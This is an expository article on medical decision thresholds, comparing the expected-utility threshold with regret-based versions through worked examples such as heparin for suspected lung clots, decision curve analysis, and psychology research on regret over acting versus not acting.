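# Regret-based and dual-process decision thresholds as alternatives to expected utility

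## The expected-utility threshold for acting under uncertainty

A decision threshold is the probability of some condition at which acting and not acting are equally good. One should act only when the probability is above this threshold. Most work on such thresholds comes from medicine, where the condition is usually a disease and the action a treatment. The standard threshold comes from expected utility theory, which is based only on outcomes and their probabilities. Since the late 1990s, the physician Benjamin Djulbegovic, the mathematician Iztok Hozo and their colleagues have proposed other thresholds that also account for people's regret over mistakes and the role of intuition in their choices.

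A doctor sees a patient with chest pain and shortness of breath. The cause may be a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs, or something much less serious. Symptoms are a poor guide, and doctors find only one clot for every 10 to 20 patients in whom they suspect one, according to the review *How to Combat Over-Testing for Patients Suspected of Pulmonary Embolism*. Scans help but are often inconclusive, according to Djulbegovic and colleagues in *Dual processing model of medical decision-making* (2012). Suppose the doctor has no further test to order. She can give anticoagulants, drugs that hinder clotting, starting with heparin. They prevent most deaths from lung clots, but they can cause life-threatening bleeding whether or not the patient has a clot.

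To compare her options, she needs a probability p that the patient has the disease and a utility for each outcome, a number for how good that outcome is. The expected utility of an option is the sum of its outcomes' utilities, each multiplied by its probability. *Decision Theory in Medicine* (Albert, 1978) illustrates this with the choice of whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 50%. Staying dry in the rain has utility 1, getting wet 0, carrying an umbrella on a dry day 0.9, and going without one on a dry day 1. Taking the umbrella then has an expected utility of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.95, and leaving it at home has 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.50, so one should take it. The threshold is the chance of rain below which it is better to leave the umbrella at home.

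### Deriving the threshold

Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer worked out the general answer for medicine in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1975. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, restate their model with four utilities:

- U1: the patient has the disease and gets treatment
- U2: the patient does not have the disease and gets treatment
- U3: the patient has the disease and gets no treatment
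- U4: the patient does not have the disease and gets no treatment

The net benefit, B = U1 − U3, is how much better treating is than not treating when the disease is present. The net harm, H = U4 − U2, is how much worse treating is than not treating when the disease is absent. At the threshold both options have the same expected utility:

p·U1 + (1 − p)·U2 = p·U3 + (1 − p)·U4

p·B = (1 − p)·H

p = H / (B + H)

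The expected-utility threshold is H / (B + H), where B is the benefit and H is the harm. Dividing top and bottom by H gives 1 / (1 + B/H), the form most papers use, which shows that only the ratio of benefit to harm matters. In the umbrella case, B is 1 and H is 0.1, so the umbrella is worth carrying once the chance of rain passes about 9%.

The threshold falls as the ratio of benefit to harm rises. *How do physicians decide to treat* (Djulbegovic, Elqayam and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a treatment whose benefit is nine times its harm, which a doctor should prescribe when the probability of disease is above 10%.

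| B/H | Threshold |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 66.7% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 33.3% |
| 4 | 20% |
| 9 | 10% |
| 19 | 5% |
| 99 | 1% |

Thresholds above one half are less common in medicine, but they occur. For one form of acute leukaemia, the 2012 paper puts the benefit of a donor stem-cell transplant at 12 percentage points of survival without leukaemia and its harm at 16 points of mortality from the treatment. The threshold is therefore 16 / (16 + 12), so a doctor should recommend the transplant only if the probability of relapse is at least 57.1%.

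The formula can also be used in reverse. Nixon, Momotaz and colleagues (2024), in *From Pre-test and Post-test Probabilities to Medical Decision Making*, argue that few clinicians use Pauker and Kassirer's method because it requires a number for every outcome in advance. They instead start from the probability of disease, p, and compute (1 − p)/p, the ratio of benefit to harm at which treatment would break even. For a patient with a 20% chance of disease, the ratio is 4, so treatment makes sense only if failing to treat a sick patient is at least four times as bad as treating a healthy one. Their example is a healthy 35-year-old woman with bacteria in her urine, no symptoms, and about a 6% chance of developing any, which gives a ratio of about 16. Her doctor only has to judge whether leaving an infection untreated could plausibly be 16 times as bad as giving antibiotics unnecessarily, without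 putting a number on the harm of antibiotic resistance.

### The clot example in numbers

The 2012 paper takes mortality from an untreated lung clot to be 25%. Heparin cuts that by 70% to 90%, to between 7.5% and 2.5%. In the worst case for treatment, the benefit (B) is 17.5 percentage points and the harm (H) is a 5% risk of life-threatening bleeding. The threshold is therefore 5 / (17.5 + 5), or 22.2%.

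If 1,000 patients each have a 10% chance of a clot, treating them all prevents 17.5 deaths among the 100 who have one and causes 45 dangerous bleeds among the 900 who don't. At a 50% chance, treatment prevents 87.5 deaths and causes 25 bleeds. At 22.2%, the two numbers are equal, at about 39 each.

The paper also gives a best case, but the figures are inconsistent. It lists B as 22.5 points, H as 0.037%, the ratio as 60.8 and the threshold as 1.6%. However, 22.5 divided by 0.037 is about 608, which would put the threshold near 0.16%. A ratio of 60.8 requires H to be 0.37%, so the most likely explanation is a misplaced decimal point in the printed harm.

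The worst-case arithmetic is correct, but its inputs are rough. It counts a life-threatening bleed as equal to a death, which overstates the harm if most of these patients survive. It also doesn't subtract the harm of bleeding in patients who have a clot from B, as a net benefit should. *A Convenient Framework for Health and Medical Decision-Making Processes*, by Gouvernet, Fieschi and Giorgi, comments on the 1975 paper and lists among the model's assumptions that a treated patient who has the illness bears the same cost as one who doesn't, and also gets the benefit. Subtracting 5 points for bleeding from 17.5 lowers B to 12.5 and raises the threshold to 28.6%.

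Other inputs move the threshold much further. A teaching lecture, *Treatment Thresholds & Value of Information*, uses a benefit of 0.240 and a harm of 0.008 for the same decision, which gives a threshold of 3.2%. The review of over-testing puts the share of symptomatic clots that kill at 10%. Replacing the 25% with this figure, while keeping the other worst-case figures, reduces B to 7 points and raises the threshold to 41.7%. That threshold is probably too high, because the 10% may include some treated patients. The average patient with a suspected clot has a 5% to 10% chance of having one, and so should get heparin under the lecture's figures but not under the worst-case ones.

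Pauker and Kassirer expected this kind of problem and proposed sensitivity analysis, which means repeating the calculation with other plausible values to see whether the choice changes. It does change for the average suspected clot, so the formula can't determine the choice without a more precise estimate of the bleeding risk.

### Two ways to be wrong

A doctor who doesn't know whether the disease is present can make two mistakes. She can treat a patient who doesn't have it, a wrong action, which costs H. Or she can fail to treat a patient who does, a wrong inaction, which costs B. At the threshold the expected costs of these errors, (1 − p)·H and p·B, are equal. (Later models attach regret to each error.)

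The same reasoning applies outside medicine. *Decision threshold models in medical decision making* (Scarffe, Coates and colleagues, 2024) compares treatment thresholds to standards of proof in court, where the errors are jailing an innocent person and letting a guilty one go. Someone who thinks jailing an innocent person is nine times as bad as letting a guilty one go should want 90% certainty before convicting. Deciding whether to withhold an AI system that may be dangerous has the same structure, where the wrong action is withholding a safe system and the wrong inaction is releasing a dangerous one.

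Gouvernet and colleagues note that the 1975 model assumes a single possible illness and a well-defined treatment that works. It also assumes the doctor has no more tests to order. Pauker and Kassirer dropped that last assumption in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), which replaces the single threshold with two: one between withholding treatment and testing, and one between testing and treating without testing.

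A less obvious condition is that the utilities must not depend on the probability of disease. Djulbegovic and colleagues (2018) illustrate the problem with a trial of the anticoagulant rivaroxaban in patients who had already had one clot. Clots recurred in 7.1% of patients on placebo and 1.3% of those on the drug, a relative reduction of about 81%, and they put the added bleeding at 4.8%. If the new clot is treated as both the disease whose probability is in question and the outcome that treatment prevents, the calculation counts it twice and gives an absurd threshold of 83%. The calculation should instead take the patient's tendency to clot as certain and find how high the risk of recurrence must be to justify treatment. That threshold is 0.048 / 0.812, or 5.9%, which is below the 7.1% recurrence rate on placebo.

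### Where doctors depart from it

Doctors' own thresholds are often far from the calculated ones. de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues (2023), in *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB*, reviewed the research on tuberculosis, where doctors must often decide without a firm diagnosis. Calculated thresholds are around 2% to 3%, yet most physicians say they would not treat a patient whose probability of disease was below 20% to 50%. The gap seems to come from how doctors combine their estimates of the risks into a threshold, rather than from errors in the estimates themselves. In a study of 242 health professionals in India, Pakistan and Bangladesh, the threshold calculated from the respondents' own estimates was 2.9% and the one calculated from figures in the literature was 5.9%, while the threshold they stated directly was 25%.

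Doctors' thresholds move in the direction the formula requires. In a South African study that presented clinicians with hypothetical patients who had HIV and possible tuberculosis, the threshold was 79.6% for a stable inpatient and 3.4% for an unstable one, who has far more to lose from a missed diagnosis.

Doctors' stated thresholds may also exaggerate how far their practice departs from the expected-utility threshold. *What constitutes high risk for venous thromboembolism?* (Mittman, Hu and colleagues, 2026) examined how high a hospital inpatient's risk of a clot should be before giving preventive anticoagulants. In its decision model, the drugs had a net benefit for patients at risks of 0.3% or more and were cost-effective at 1.0% or more. The median threshold for "high risk" among 214 surveyed physicians was 5%. But in the records of 47,889 patients, the predicted risk at which half received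 the drug was 1.25%, close to the cost-effectiveness threshold. I would give the 1.25% figure little weight, because 61% of all the patients got the drug and only about a quarter had a predicted risk that high.

Expected utility theory is about what people ought to do, so doctors don't refute it by ignoring its threshold, but it matters why they ignore it. Djulbegovic and colleagues noted in 2014 that few people can multiply 3.4578 by 4,678 in their heads, but they accept a calculator's answer. If doctors were only making mistakes of that sort, showing them the right threshold would be enough. If they still refused to follow it, they would have to be weighing something the formula omits. The treatment of lung clots suggested that they were, because few clinicians would give anticoagulants at the low probabilities the formula allows, and most experts advised waiting for near certainty (above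 95%). Regret over harming a patient who needed no treatment and reliance on intuition were obvious candidates for the missing element. Other explanations, such as double counting or patients who mind a bleed more or less than a clot, leave expected utility theory intact. Regret has drawn the most interest. Of the 68 articles in Scarffe and colleagues' review that named a theory behind their alternative thresholds, 24 used it.

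## Expected regret and why it usually gives the same threshold

Regret in these models starts out as a quantity rather than a feeling. Hilden and Glasziou (1996), in *Regret graphs, diagnostic uncertainty and youdens index*, define it as the difference in outcome between the action someone took and the action that would have been best in retrospect. A doctor who gives heparin to a patient without a clot has a regret equal to the harm of the drug. If the patient does have a clot, her regret is zero even if he dies, because withholding the drug would not have saved him.

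With two actions and two possible conditions, there are four regrets:

| | Disease present (probability p) | Disease absent (probability 1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| Treat | 0 | H |
| Do not treat | B | 0 |

B is the regret of omission, from failing to act when one should have, and H is the regret of commission, from acting when one should not have. These are the same B and H as before, because the benefit an untreated sick patient misses is the shortfall from the best action.

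The expected regret of an action is the average of its row, weighted by the probabilities. For treating it is (1 − p)·H, and for not treating it is p·B. The doctor is indifferent when the two are equal:

p·B = (1 − p)·H

p = H / (B + H)

This is the same as the expected-utility threshold. In the worst case for heparin, where B is 17.5 percentage points and H is 5, the expected regret for a patient with a 10% chance of a clot is 4.5 points for treating and 1.75 for not treating. A doctor who minimizes expected regret would therefore withhold the drug, and so would one who maximizes expected utility.

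### Why the two rules agree

The agreement also holds outside medicine and with more than two actions. In the earlier umbrella example, with a 50% chance of rain, carrying the umbrella has an expected utility of 0.95 and leaving it at home has 0.50. Someone who knew the weather in advance would carry it only on wet days and always get a utility of 1, so the expected regret is 0.05 for carrying it and 0.50 for leaving it. Each option's expected utility and expected regret add up to 1.

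In general:

expected regret of an action = expected utility of always choosing correctly − expected utility of that action

The first term on the right is the same for every action, so ranking actions from lowest to highest expected regret gives the same order as ranking them from highest to lowest expected utility. Halpern (2013), in *Weighted regret-based likelihood*, describes this equivalence as well known. The equivalence requires a single probability for each possible state of the world. Someone who can only give a range of probabilities, and who judges each action by its worst expected regret over that range, may choose differently.

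Halpern also points out that adding a new option can increase the regret of all the old ones, because regret depends on what else one could have done. With a single probability distribution, however, the new option increases their expected regret by the same amount, so their order stays the same.

Djulbegovic, Hozo and two colleagues noted in *Acceptable regret in medical decision making* (1999) that minimising expected regret leads to the same decision as maximising expected utility in most cases. For regret as defined here, algebra shows that the two always agree. They also agree if regret is proportional to lost utility rather than equal to it. If every unit of lost utility produces three units of regret, both sides of the equation triple and the threshold stays the same.

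So expected regret alone can't explain why doctors hesitate to give anticoagulants at the low probabilities the formula allows. An explanation needs another assumption, such as that regret is out of proportion to the loss.

### The tent graph

Even where regret changes no decision, it makes some problems easier to visualize. Hilden and Glasziou draw decisions as "tent graphs", which plot expected regret against the probability of disease. As the probability goes from 0 to 1, the line for not treating rises from 0 to B, and the line for treating falls from H to 0. A doctor who always picks the better action follows whichever line is lower, so expected regret rises until the lines cross and then falls, tracing the outline of a tent.

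The figures for heparin, in percentage points, are:

| Chance of a clot | Regret of treating | Regret of not treating | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 4.5 | 1.75 | 1.75 |
| 22.2% | 3.9 | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| 50% | 2.5 | 8.75 | 2.5 |
| 100% | 0 | 17.5 | 0 |

The peak is at the threshold, p = H / (B + H). Its height is p·B, or BH / (B + H), which is 3.9 points here. At the threshold, treating and not treating are equally good, but the expected loss from not knowing the diagnosis is greatest.

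That expected regret is also the most that any test could be worth, since a perfect test would eliminate it. *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests* gives a formula for the value of a test in terms of expected utility. For a perfect test, the formula reduces to p·B below the threshold and (1 − p)·H above it, which are the two sides of the tent.

Real tests make mistakes. Suppose a free and harmless test for clots has a sensitivity of 90%, meaning that it detects 90% of clots, and a specificity of 80%, meaning that it correctly clears 80% of patients without one. If the doctor follows the result, her expected regret is:

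p × 0.1 × 17.5 + (1 − p) × 0.2 × 5

For a patient with a 10% chance of a clot, the test lowers expected regret from 1.75 points to about 1.08, a reduction of 39%. At the treatment threshold, where expected regret without the test is highest, the test lowers it from 3.9 points to 1.2, a reduction of 70%. Hilden and Glasziou show that the largest proportional reduction a test can achieve is Youden's index, a common measure of accuracy equal to sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. Here that is 0.9 + 0.8 − 1, or 0.7.

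The test's line lies below the tent only for probabilities between about 6% and 70%. Outside that range the doctor would do better to ignore the result, and so has no reason to order the test. For a test without costs of its own, these two points are the testing thresholds that Pauker and Kassirer added in 1980. Hilden and Glasziou say the graph makes the range trivial to find, even if the cost of the test depends on whether the patient has the disease.

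### Regret and decision curves

The same equivalence appears in the evaluation of prediction models. A man with a raised level of prostate-specific antigen in his blood may have prostate cancer, but most men with a raised level don't. His doctor can order a biopsy, skip it, or first estimate his risk with a statistical model. Decision curve analysis, which Vickers and Elkin introduced in 2006, compares three policies: biopsy everyone, biopsy nobody, or biopsy those whose predicted risk is above the threshold.

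It gives each policy a score, also called net benefit, though this is not the B used above. For a threshold t and n patients, the score is:

true positives / n − (false positives / n) × t / (1 − t)

The last factor, H/B, is the exchange rate between an unnecessary biopsy and a cancer found. *Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models* suggests finding it by asking a doctor for the maximum number of patients she would biopsy to find one cancer. If she answers five, she would accept four unnecessary biopsies to find one cancer, so her threshold is 20%.

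Suppose 200 of 1,000 men have cancer, and at that threshold a model selects 160 of them and 240 of the others. The table shows the score of each policy and its expected regret, counting one missed cancer as one unit of regret:

| Policy | Cancers found | Unnecessary biopsies | Score per man | Expected regret per man |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biopsy nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Biopsy everyone | 200 | 800 | 0 | 0.20 |
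| Follow the model | 160 | 240 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The last two columns always add up to 0.20, the share of men with cancer, so the policy with the highest score has the lowest expected regret.

Tsalatsanis, Hozo and colleagues, including Vickers, prove this in general in *A regret theory approach to decision curve analysis* (2010). They start with the expected regret of following the model, which is the regret over missed cancers plus the regret over unnecessary biopsies. Then they divide by B, so that only the ratio of harm to benefit remains, and subtract the result from the expected regret of biopsying nobody. The difference matches Vickers and Elkin's score term for term.

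In their example, a model for prostate biopsy had the lowest expected regret for thresholds from about 8% to 42%. Based on discussions with clinicians, they believed that reasonable thresholds lie between 10% and 40%, so they recommended the model regardless of the doctor's exact preferences. An ordinary decision curve would have led to the same recommendation. The regret derivation is simpler, as they say, but that doesn't improve the resulting advice. Their case for regret depends more on a new way of finding a person's threshold.

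### Measuring regret as a feeling

That method is the dual visual analogue scale, a pair of scales from 0 (no regret) to 100 (the most regret the person could feel). On one, the doctor rates how much she would regret failing to give necessary treatment, and on the other, how much she would regret giving unnecessary treatment. These ratings replace B and H in the formula. If she rates the omission 60 and the unnecessary treatment 30, her threshold is 1 / (1 + 60/30), or 33%.

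*Extensions to Regret-based Decision Curve Analysis* (Tsalatsanis, Barnes and colleagues, 2011) applies the scales to terminally ill patients choosing between hospice care and further treatment. Here the condition is that the patient will die within six months, and the action is referral to a hospice. A patient who rates a missed referral at 50 and an unnecessary one at 25 also has a threshold of 33%. Someone who feels both regrets more intensely, but in the same proportion, has the same threshold.

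However, small differences in the ratio between the two regrets can change the advice. The 2010 paper describes two hypothetical doctors considering a prostate biopsy for a man with a 20% chance of cancer. One rates her regret over a missed biopsy at 50 and over an unnecessary one at 10, which gives a threshold of about 17%, so she recommends the biopsy. The other's ratings are 70 and 60, which give a threshold of 46%, so that doctor advises against it.

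Older ways of measuring preferences take more work. In a standard gamble, people say what risk of death they would accept for a chance of full health, and in a time trade-off, they say how many years of life they would give up for full health. Tsalatsanis and colleagues argue that these methods take too long, are hard to understand and can produce biased answers. A single rating scale is easy to use, but people don't have to trade one bad outcome against another when they use it. With two scales they do, at least indirectly, and a doctor can judge a treatment as a whole instead of putting a number on each of its effects.

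The regret ratings may not measure differences in utility, which is how the 2010 paper enters them in the formula. This use is correct if felt regret is proportional to the loss, and the scales are then just a convenient way to measure the ratio of B to H. Otherwise, they can give a threshold that differs from the one expected utility gives. For example, a doctor may accept the worst-case figures for heparin, where the benefit is 3.5 times the harm and the threshold is 22.2%, but still feel that causing a dangerous bleed would be as hard to live with as failing to treat a clot. Her equal ratings would give a threshold of 50%. We can't tell from them whether she has a good reason to weigh the bleed more heavily than the figures imply or simply finds it more painful to have caused one.

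The scale also stops at 100, so with whole-number ratings the lowest threshold above zero is about 1%, which comes from answers of 100 and 1. A doctor can express a lower threshold only by rating the unnecessary treatment 0.

For that rating, the 2010 paper correctly notes that B/H is undefined when H is zero, but wrongly concludes that the threshold is 100%, meaning that only certainty of disease would justify treatment. The correct threshold is 0, because the formula written as H / (B + H) gives 0 / B. If unnecessary treatment causes no regret, any chance of disease justifies treatment. A threshold of 100% belongs to the opposite case, in which failing to treat causes no regret and B is zero. The error would matter in practice, because a patient who wouldn't mind an unnecessary hospice referral should get one readily, but a threshold of 100% would deny it to her unless her death within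 six months were certain.

### When treatment prevents the event

There is one published case in which the regret and expected-utility formulas differ even without any appeal to feelings. Hozo, Tsalatsanis and Djulbegovic (2016), in *Expected utility versus expected regret theory versions of decision curve analysis*, consider a condition that is a future event, such as death, which treatment may prevent. If r is the share of events that treatment prevents, treating lowers the probability of the event from p to p(1 − r). They derive these thresholds:

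- expected utility: H / (B + H − r·Δ)
- expected regret: H / (B + H − r·H)

Here Δ is U1 − U2, the utility of a treated patient who has the event minus that of a treated patient who doesn't. The thresholds agree only if r is zero, so that treatment prevents no events, or if Δ equals H. In an example about hospice referral, using a prediction model was the best strategy at almost every threshold under the expected-utility version, while under the regret version, sending everyone to a hospice was best at higher thresholds.

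But as r rises, the regret formula's denominator shrinks and the threshold goes up. This strangely implies that a doctor should be more reluctant to use a treatment the better it is at preventing deaths.

Suppose the utilities are 0 for a patient who dies untreated, 10 for one who dies despite treatment (which gave him some extra time), 95 for one who survives with treatment, and 100 for one who survives without it. B is then 10, H is 5 and Δ is −85. If treatment prevents no deaths, both thresholds are 33%. If it prevents 80% of them, the expected-utility threshold falls to 6%, as one would hope, but the regret threshold rises to 45%.

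The reason is how Hozo and colleagues count regret. They assign the regret H to every treated patient who doesn't die, including those who would have died without treatment. In hindsight, treating those patients was the right choice, and the doctor has nothing to regret. Counting each kind of patient separately gives:

| Patient | Probability | Regret of treating | Regret of not treating |
|---|---|---|---|
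| Dies either way | p(1 − r) | 0 | 10 |
| Dies only if untreated | p·r | 0 | 95 |
| Survives either way | 1 − p | 5 | 0 |

When r is 0.8, the expected regret of not treating is p × (0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 95), or 78p, and the expected regret of treating is 5(1 − p). The two are equal when p is 5/83, or about 6%, which is the expected-utility threshold. This follows from the general proof, which applies whenever regret compares what each action would have done for the same patient.

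A correct calculation of the regret version also needs a value for Δ, because the regret of not treating a patient whom treatment would have saved is U2 − U3, which equals B − Δ. Hozo and colleagues prefer the regret version partly because they believe it doesn't require Δ.

Their formula might still describe how some doctors feel. A doctor can't tell which of her surviving patients the treatment saved, so she may wonder whether each of them needed it. If she does, the regret she feels is no longer the shortfall from the best action, and the two rules may give different thresholds.

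## Regret over acting and regret over not acting

Expected regret gives the same threshold as expected utility as long as felt regret is proportional to the loss. Psychologists have tested this condition by comparing people's regret over bad outcomes that follow an action with their regret over identical outcomes that follow from doing nothing. If the same loss causes more regret after an action, a doctor who wants to avoid regret will need a higher probability of disease before she treats.

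The best-known test is a story that Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1982. Paul owns shares in company A, considers switching to company B and decides against it. George owns shares in company B and switches to company A. Both then find out that they would have been $1,200 better off with company B. A large majority of readers thought that George, who had acted, would feel more regret, a result psychologists call the action effect. Kahneman and Tversky argued that people find it easier to imagine not having done something they did than having done something they didn't, so George's better outcome seems closer to what happened.

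Baron and Ritov (1994) repeated the test with 62 students in Israel in *Reference points and omission bias*. About 68% thought the investor who had not switched would feel better, and about 30% thought the one who had switched would. The split was nearly the same whether both investors had made or lost money. When the investors had ended up with the better of the two companies, a small majority thought the one who had switched would be happier, but that difference could be due to chance.

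Baron and Ritov discouraged their students from answering that both investors would feel the same, and many other researchers have not offered that answer. Ioannis Evangelidis and Manissa Gunadi tested how this affects results in seven experiments, according to Esade's *Do we really feel stronger emotions when we act?*. People who had to pick one character tended to pick the one who had acted, but most people answered "they feel the same" when they could. With that option available, those who expected stronger feelings after an action were a minority in six of the seven experiments. A figure like 68% may therefore combine a small group who expect a difference with a larger group who expect none but had to choose. The participants were judging other people's feelings, however, and might expect something different of their own.

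### Changing course or doing something new

Part of the effect also depends on the characters' starting position. Sepehrinia, Nejat and Baniyaghoub (2023), in *Impact of Actor's Initial State of Engagement in a Course of Action*, gave Iranian participants pairs of stories about investments, courses, jobs and parties during the COVID-19 pandemic. Participants answered on a five-point scale with a neutral midpoint, so they did not have to choose between the two characters. When the characters already had shares or a job, and acting meant switching, participants expected more regret from the character who switched, by 0.58 standard deviations. When the characters started with nothing, and acting meant buying shares or accepting a job, the difference was 0.16 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from zero.

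Some of what looks like regret over acting may therefore be regret over abandoning an earlier choice. A doctor considering a first dose of heparin is more like someone who owns no shares than like George, so the investor story is weak evidence about the regret she would feel.

In the job story, participants even seem to have expected more regret from the unemployed person who turned the job down than from the one who took it. Sepehrinia and colleagues list the story among those in which acting led to more regret even when the character started with nothing, but their test statistic for it is negative, which on their scale means more regret over not acting. That result is more plausible, since being out of work is a good reason to act.

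### After a bad result

A reason to act can reverse the effect. Zeelenberg, van den Bos and colleagues (2002), in *The Inaction Effect in the Psychology of Regret*, told Dutch students about two football coaches whose teams had both lost their last match 4–0. For the next match, one coach fielded three new players and the other kept his team unchanged, and both teams lost 3–0. Other students read that the teams had won the earlier match 4–0, or read nothing about it.

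The table combines three experiments, with 130 students for each version of the story:

| Previous match | More regret for the coach who changed his team | More regret for the coach who did not |
|---|---|---|
| Won | 91% | 9% |
| Not mentioned | 78% | 22% |
| Lost | 31% | 69% |

These students also had to choose one coach, but forced choice can't explain the reversal, because the question was the same in every version. In one experiment, students rated each coach's regret separately on a scale from 1 to 7, and the pattern was the same. After a loss, average regret was 2.9 for the coach who made changes and 4.8 for the one who didn't.

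A further experiment varied how informative the earlier defeat was. When amateur teams had lost to other amateurs, 38 of 50 students expected the coach who changed nothing to feel more regret. Only 27 of 50 expected this when the teams had lost to professionals, which is weak evidence about whether an amateur team needs changing.

Zeelenberg and colleagues attribute the reversal to responsibility. Students held the passive coach more responsible after an earlier loss and the active coach more responsible after an earlier win, and these ratings statistically accounted for the effect of the earlier result on regret. Responsibility explains the original action effect less well. When the story didn't mention an earlier match, students rated the two coaches equally responsible (4.0 each) but still attributed somewhat more regret to the active one (4.9 against 4.0, a difference of borderline statistical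 significance).

In medicine, a patient who is getting worse resembles the team that lost 4–0. If the doctor changes nothing and the patient dies, she may regret that more than trying a treatment that failed. This regret could lower her threshold for treating.

### Recent and lifelong regrets

The order may also change with time. Thomas Gilovich and Victoria Medvec proposed in 1994 that people's recent regrets tend to be about things they did, while their long-term regrets tend to be about things they failed to do. Kahneman objected that the long-term regrets were mostly wistful and not very painful. The three then ran studies together and reported in *Varieties of regret* (1998) that these had established considerable common ground. According to Zeelenberg and colleagues, the three agreed that actions produce more "hot" regret, the immediate emotional reaction to a bad outcome.

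The evidence for a change over time is mixed. Siu Kit Yeung and Gilad Feldman repeated four of the 1994 studies in 2022. They found the same pattern in three, with weaker effects, but not in the fourth, according to FORRT's *The temporal pattern to the experience of regret*, an entry in a database of replications. The fourth study was the most realistic, since it asked people about their own recent and lifelong regrets instead of fictional characters'. Yeung and Feldman suspected that the wording was responsible, because it defined action as doing something rather than as making a change. Sepehrinia and colleagues later tested that distinction.

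Other research on personal regrets has found only small differences between actions and inactions. In *What Makes for the Most Intense Regrets?*, people described the greatest regret of their lives, which was on average about 22 years old. Inactions made up only 54% of these regrets, although they should dominate among regrets of this kind. *Investigating the content and correlates of undergraduate students' academic regrets* reports that students in a computer science course regretted omissions slightly less intensely than actions.

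If the order does change, a doctor's threshold depends on when she imagines looking back. The rating scales that Tsalatsanis and colleagues use to measure regret don't specify that time. A doctor who imagines the next morning may rate her regret over an unnecessary treatment higher than her regret over a patient she didn't treat, while one who imagines her retirement may do the reverse.

### The vaccination studies

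In 1990, Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron moved the question from feelings to choices. They asked people to imagine a flu epidemic in which their child had a 10 in 10,000 chance of dying. A vaccine would prevent the flu but would kill some children. Participants had to state the highest death rate among vaccinated children at which they would still vaccinate their own.

Someone who cares only about the child's survival should accept any vaccine death rate below 10 in 10,000. Most people's limit was well below 9. These people's limits averaged about 5, and some would accept no risk from the vaccine. Ritov and Baron called this omission bias, a preference for harm caused by not acting over equal or smaller harm caused by acting.

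A limit of 5 implies that one death from the vaccine counts as much as two from the flu. The average excludes people who weren't reluctant, so the typical weight given to a vaccine death would be lower across the whole group.

The reluctance fell sharply when Ritov and Baron said that the children killed by the vaccine were the same ones who would have died of flu. In that version, vaccinating never kills a child who would otherwise have lived, so a parent has much less to regret. Ritov, Baron and Sunstein (2012) report in *Reluctance to Vaccinate* that the reluctance rose when only an unidentified "risk group" could die from the vaccine, even though the overall risk was unchanged and no test could show who was in the group. Parents may have imagined how they would feel if they learned that their child had belonged to it.

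Connolly and Reb (2003), in *Omission Bias in Vaccination Decision*, disputed both the reported reluctance to vaccinate and the label "omission bias". They asked 103 students and 192 other adults about vaccination when the risks of the disease and the vaccine were balanced, and a clear majority of each group chose to vaccinate. They argue that problems with the earlier measures had created a false impression that most people were opposed. A common criticism is that people had to work out a trade-off between probabilities when researchers could have just asked whether they would vaccinate.

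In Connolly and Reb's data, people's intentions depended less on any general preference for action or inaction than on how much regret they expected to feel if either choice went badly. Some vaccinated to avoid regret and others refused for the same reason. Few mentioned acting or not acting when they explained their choices. Connolly and Reb also argue that a reluctance to vaccinate, even if it existed, wouldn't necessarily be a bias. (Whether regret is a legitimate reason for a choice is a separate question.)

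Baron and Ritov (2004), in *Omission bias, individual differences, and normality*, replied with new data, collected using methods they considered appropriate. They found omission bias again. They also found a preference for whatever is normal, but it was too small to explain the bias. They concluded that the bias depends largely on whether someone causes harm directly or indirectly, rather than on action as such. Some of their participants preferred harmful actions to harmful omissions. They argued that omission bias is worth worrying about even if only a substantial minority of people have it.

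Ritov and Baron's results are closer to Connolly and Reb's than the papers' titles suggest. Both pairs found large differences between people, and neither set of results supports applying one correction for omission bias to every doctor or parent. Connolly and Reb's findings give more support to a regret-based threshold, because in their account anticipated regret causes the choice and can favour either acting or not acting.

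Surveys about real vaccines also indicate that regret over not acting can be strong. *Encouraging COVID-19 vaccination by focusing on anticipated affect* reviews nine cross-sectional studies of vaccination intentions. In eight of them, people who expected to regret staying unvaccinated were more likely to intend to get vaccinated. These correlations don't show that regret changed anyone's mind, since people who already want a vaccine will expect to regret missing it. The one intervention study in that review found no significant effect on intentions, but two intervention studies of vaccination against human papillomavirus did find one, according to *Anticipated Affect That Encourages or Discourages Human Papillomavirus Vaccination*.

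Yeung, Yay and Feldman (2022) provide the best overall estimate of omission bias in *Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions*, which combines 49 effects from 21 samples. The average difference was 0.45 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.14 to 0.77), with some signs of publication bias. The effects were stronger for judgments of morality and blame than for decisions, so 0.45 is probably too high for a treatment threshold, which concerns decisions.

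### Loss, feeling and blame

A doctor who says that causing a bleed would be worse than missing a clot could mean any of three things. She may think the bleed would do this patient more damage, perhaps because he has bled before. In that case H is larger, and the expected-utility threshold already accounts for it. She may consider the two outcomes equally bad for the patient but expect to feel worse about the one she caused. Or she may expect his family, her colleagues or a court to blame her more for it. A larger loss can't explain the difference in the investor story, because both men miss out on the same $1,200. The vaccination question also compares deaths with deaths, but a parent's answer could reflect her own feelings or her fear of what others would say.

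A choice can bring more blame than its alternative but less regret. Jamison, Yay and Feldman (2020), in *Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios*, repeated a 1991 experiment by Spranca, Minsk and Baron, this time with 313 American participants. In one story, an amateur tennis player is about to play the professional Ivan Lendl in a final and knows that Lendl is allergic to cayenne pepper, which is in the house salad dressing. The amateur recommends the dressing in one ending and says nothing when Lendl orders it in another. In a second story, a witness lets the wrong driver take the blame for a car accident.

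In the 1991 experiment, each person compared the endings, and 10 of 33 thought the tennis player behaved worse when he recommended the dressing, while nobody thought he behaved worse when he stayed silent. Jamison and colleagues showed each person only one ending of each story. Participants still rated the harmful action as more immoral, by 0.45 to 0.47 standard deviations, and the person as more responsible, by 0.40 to 0.53. But they expected less regret after the action, by 0.19 to 0.26 standard deviations.

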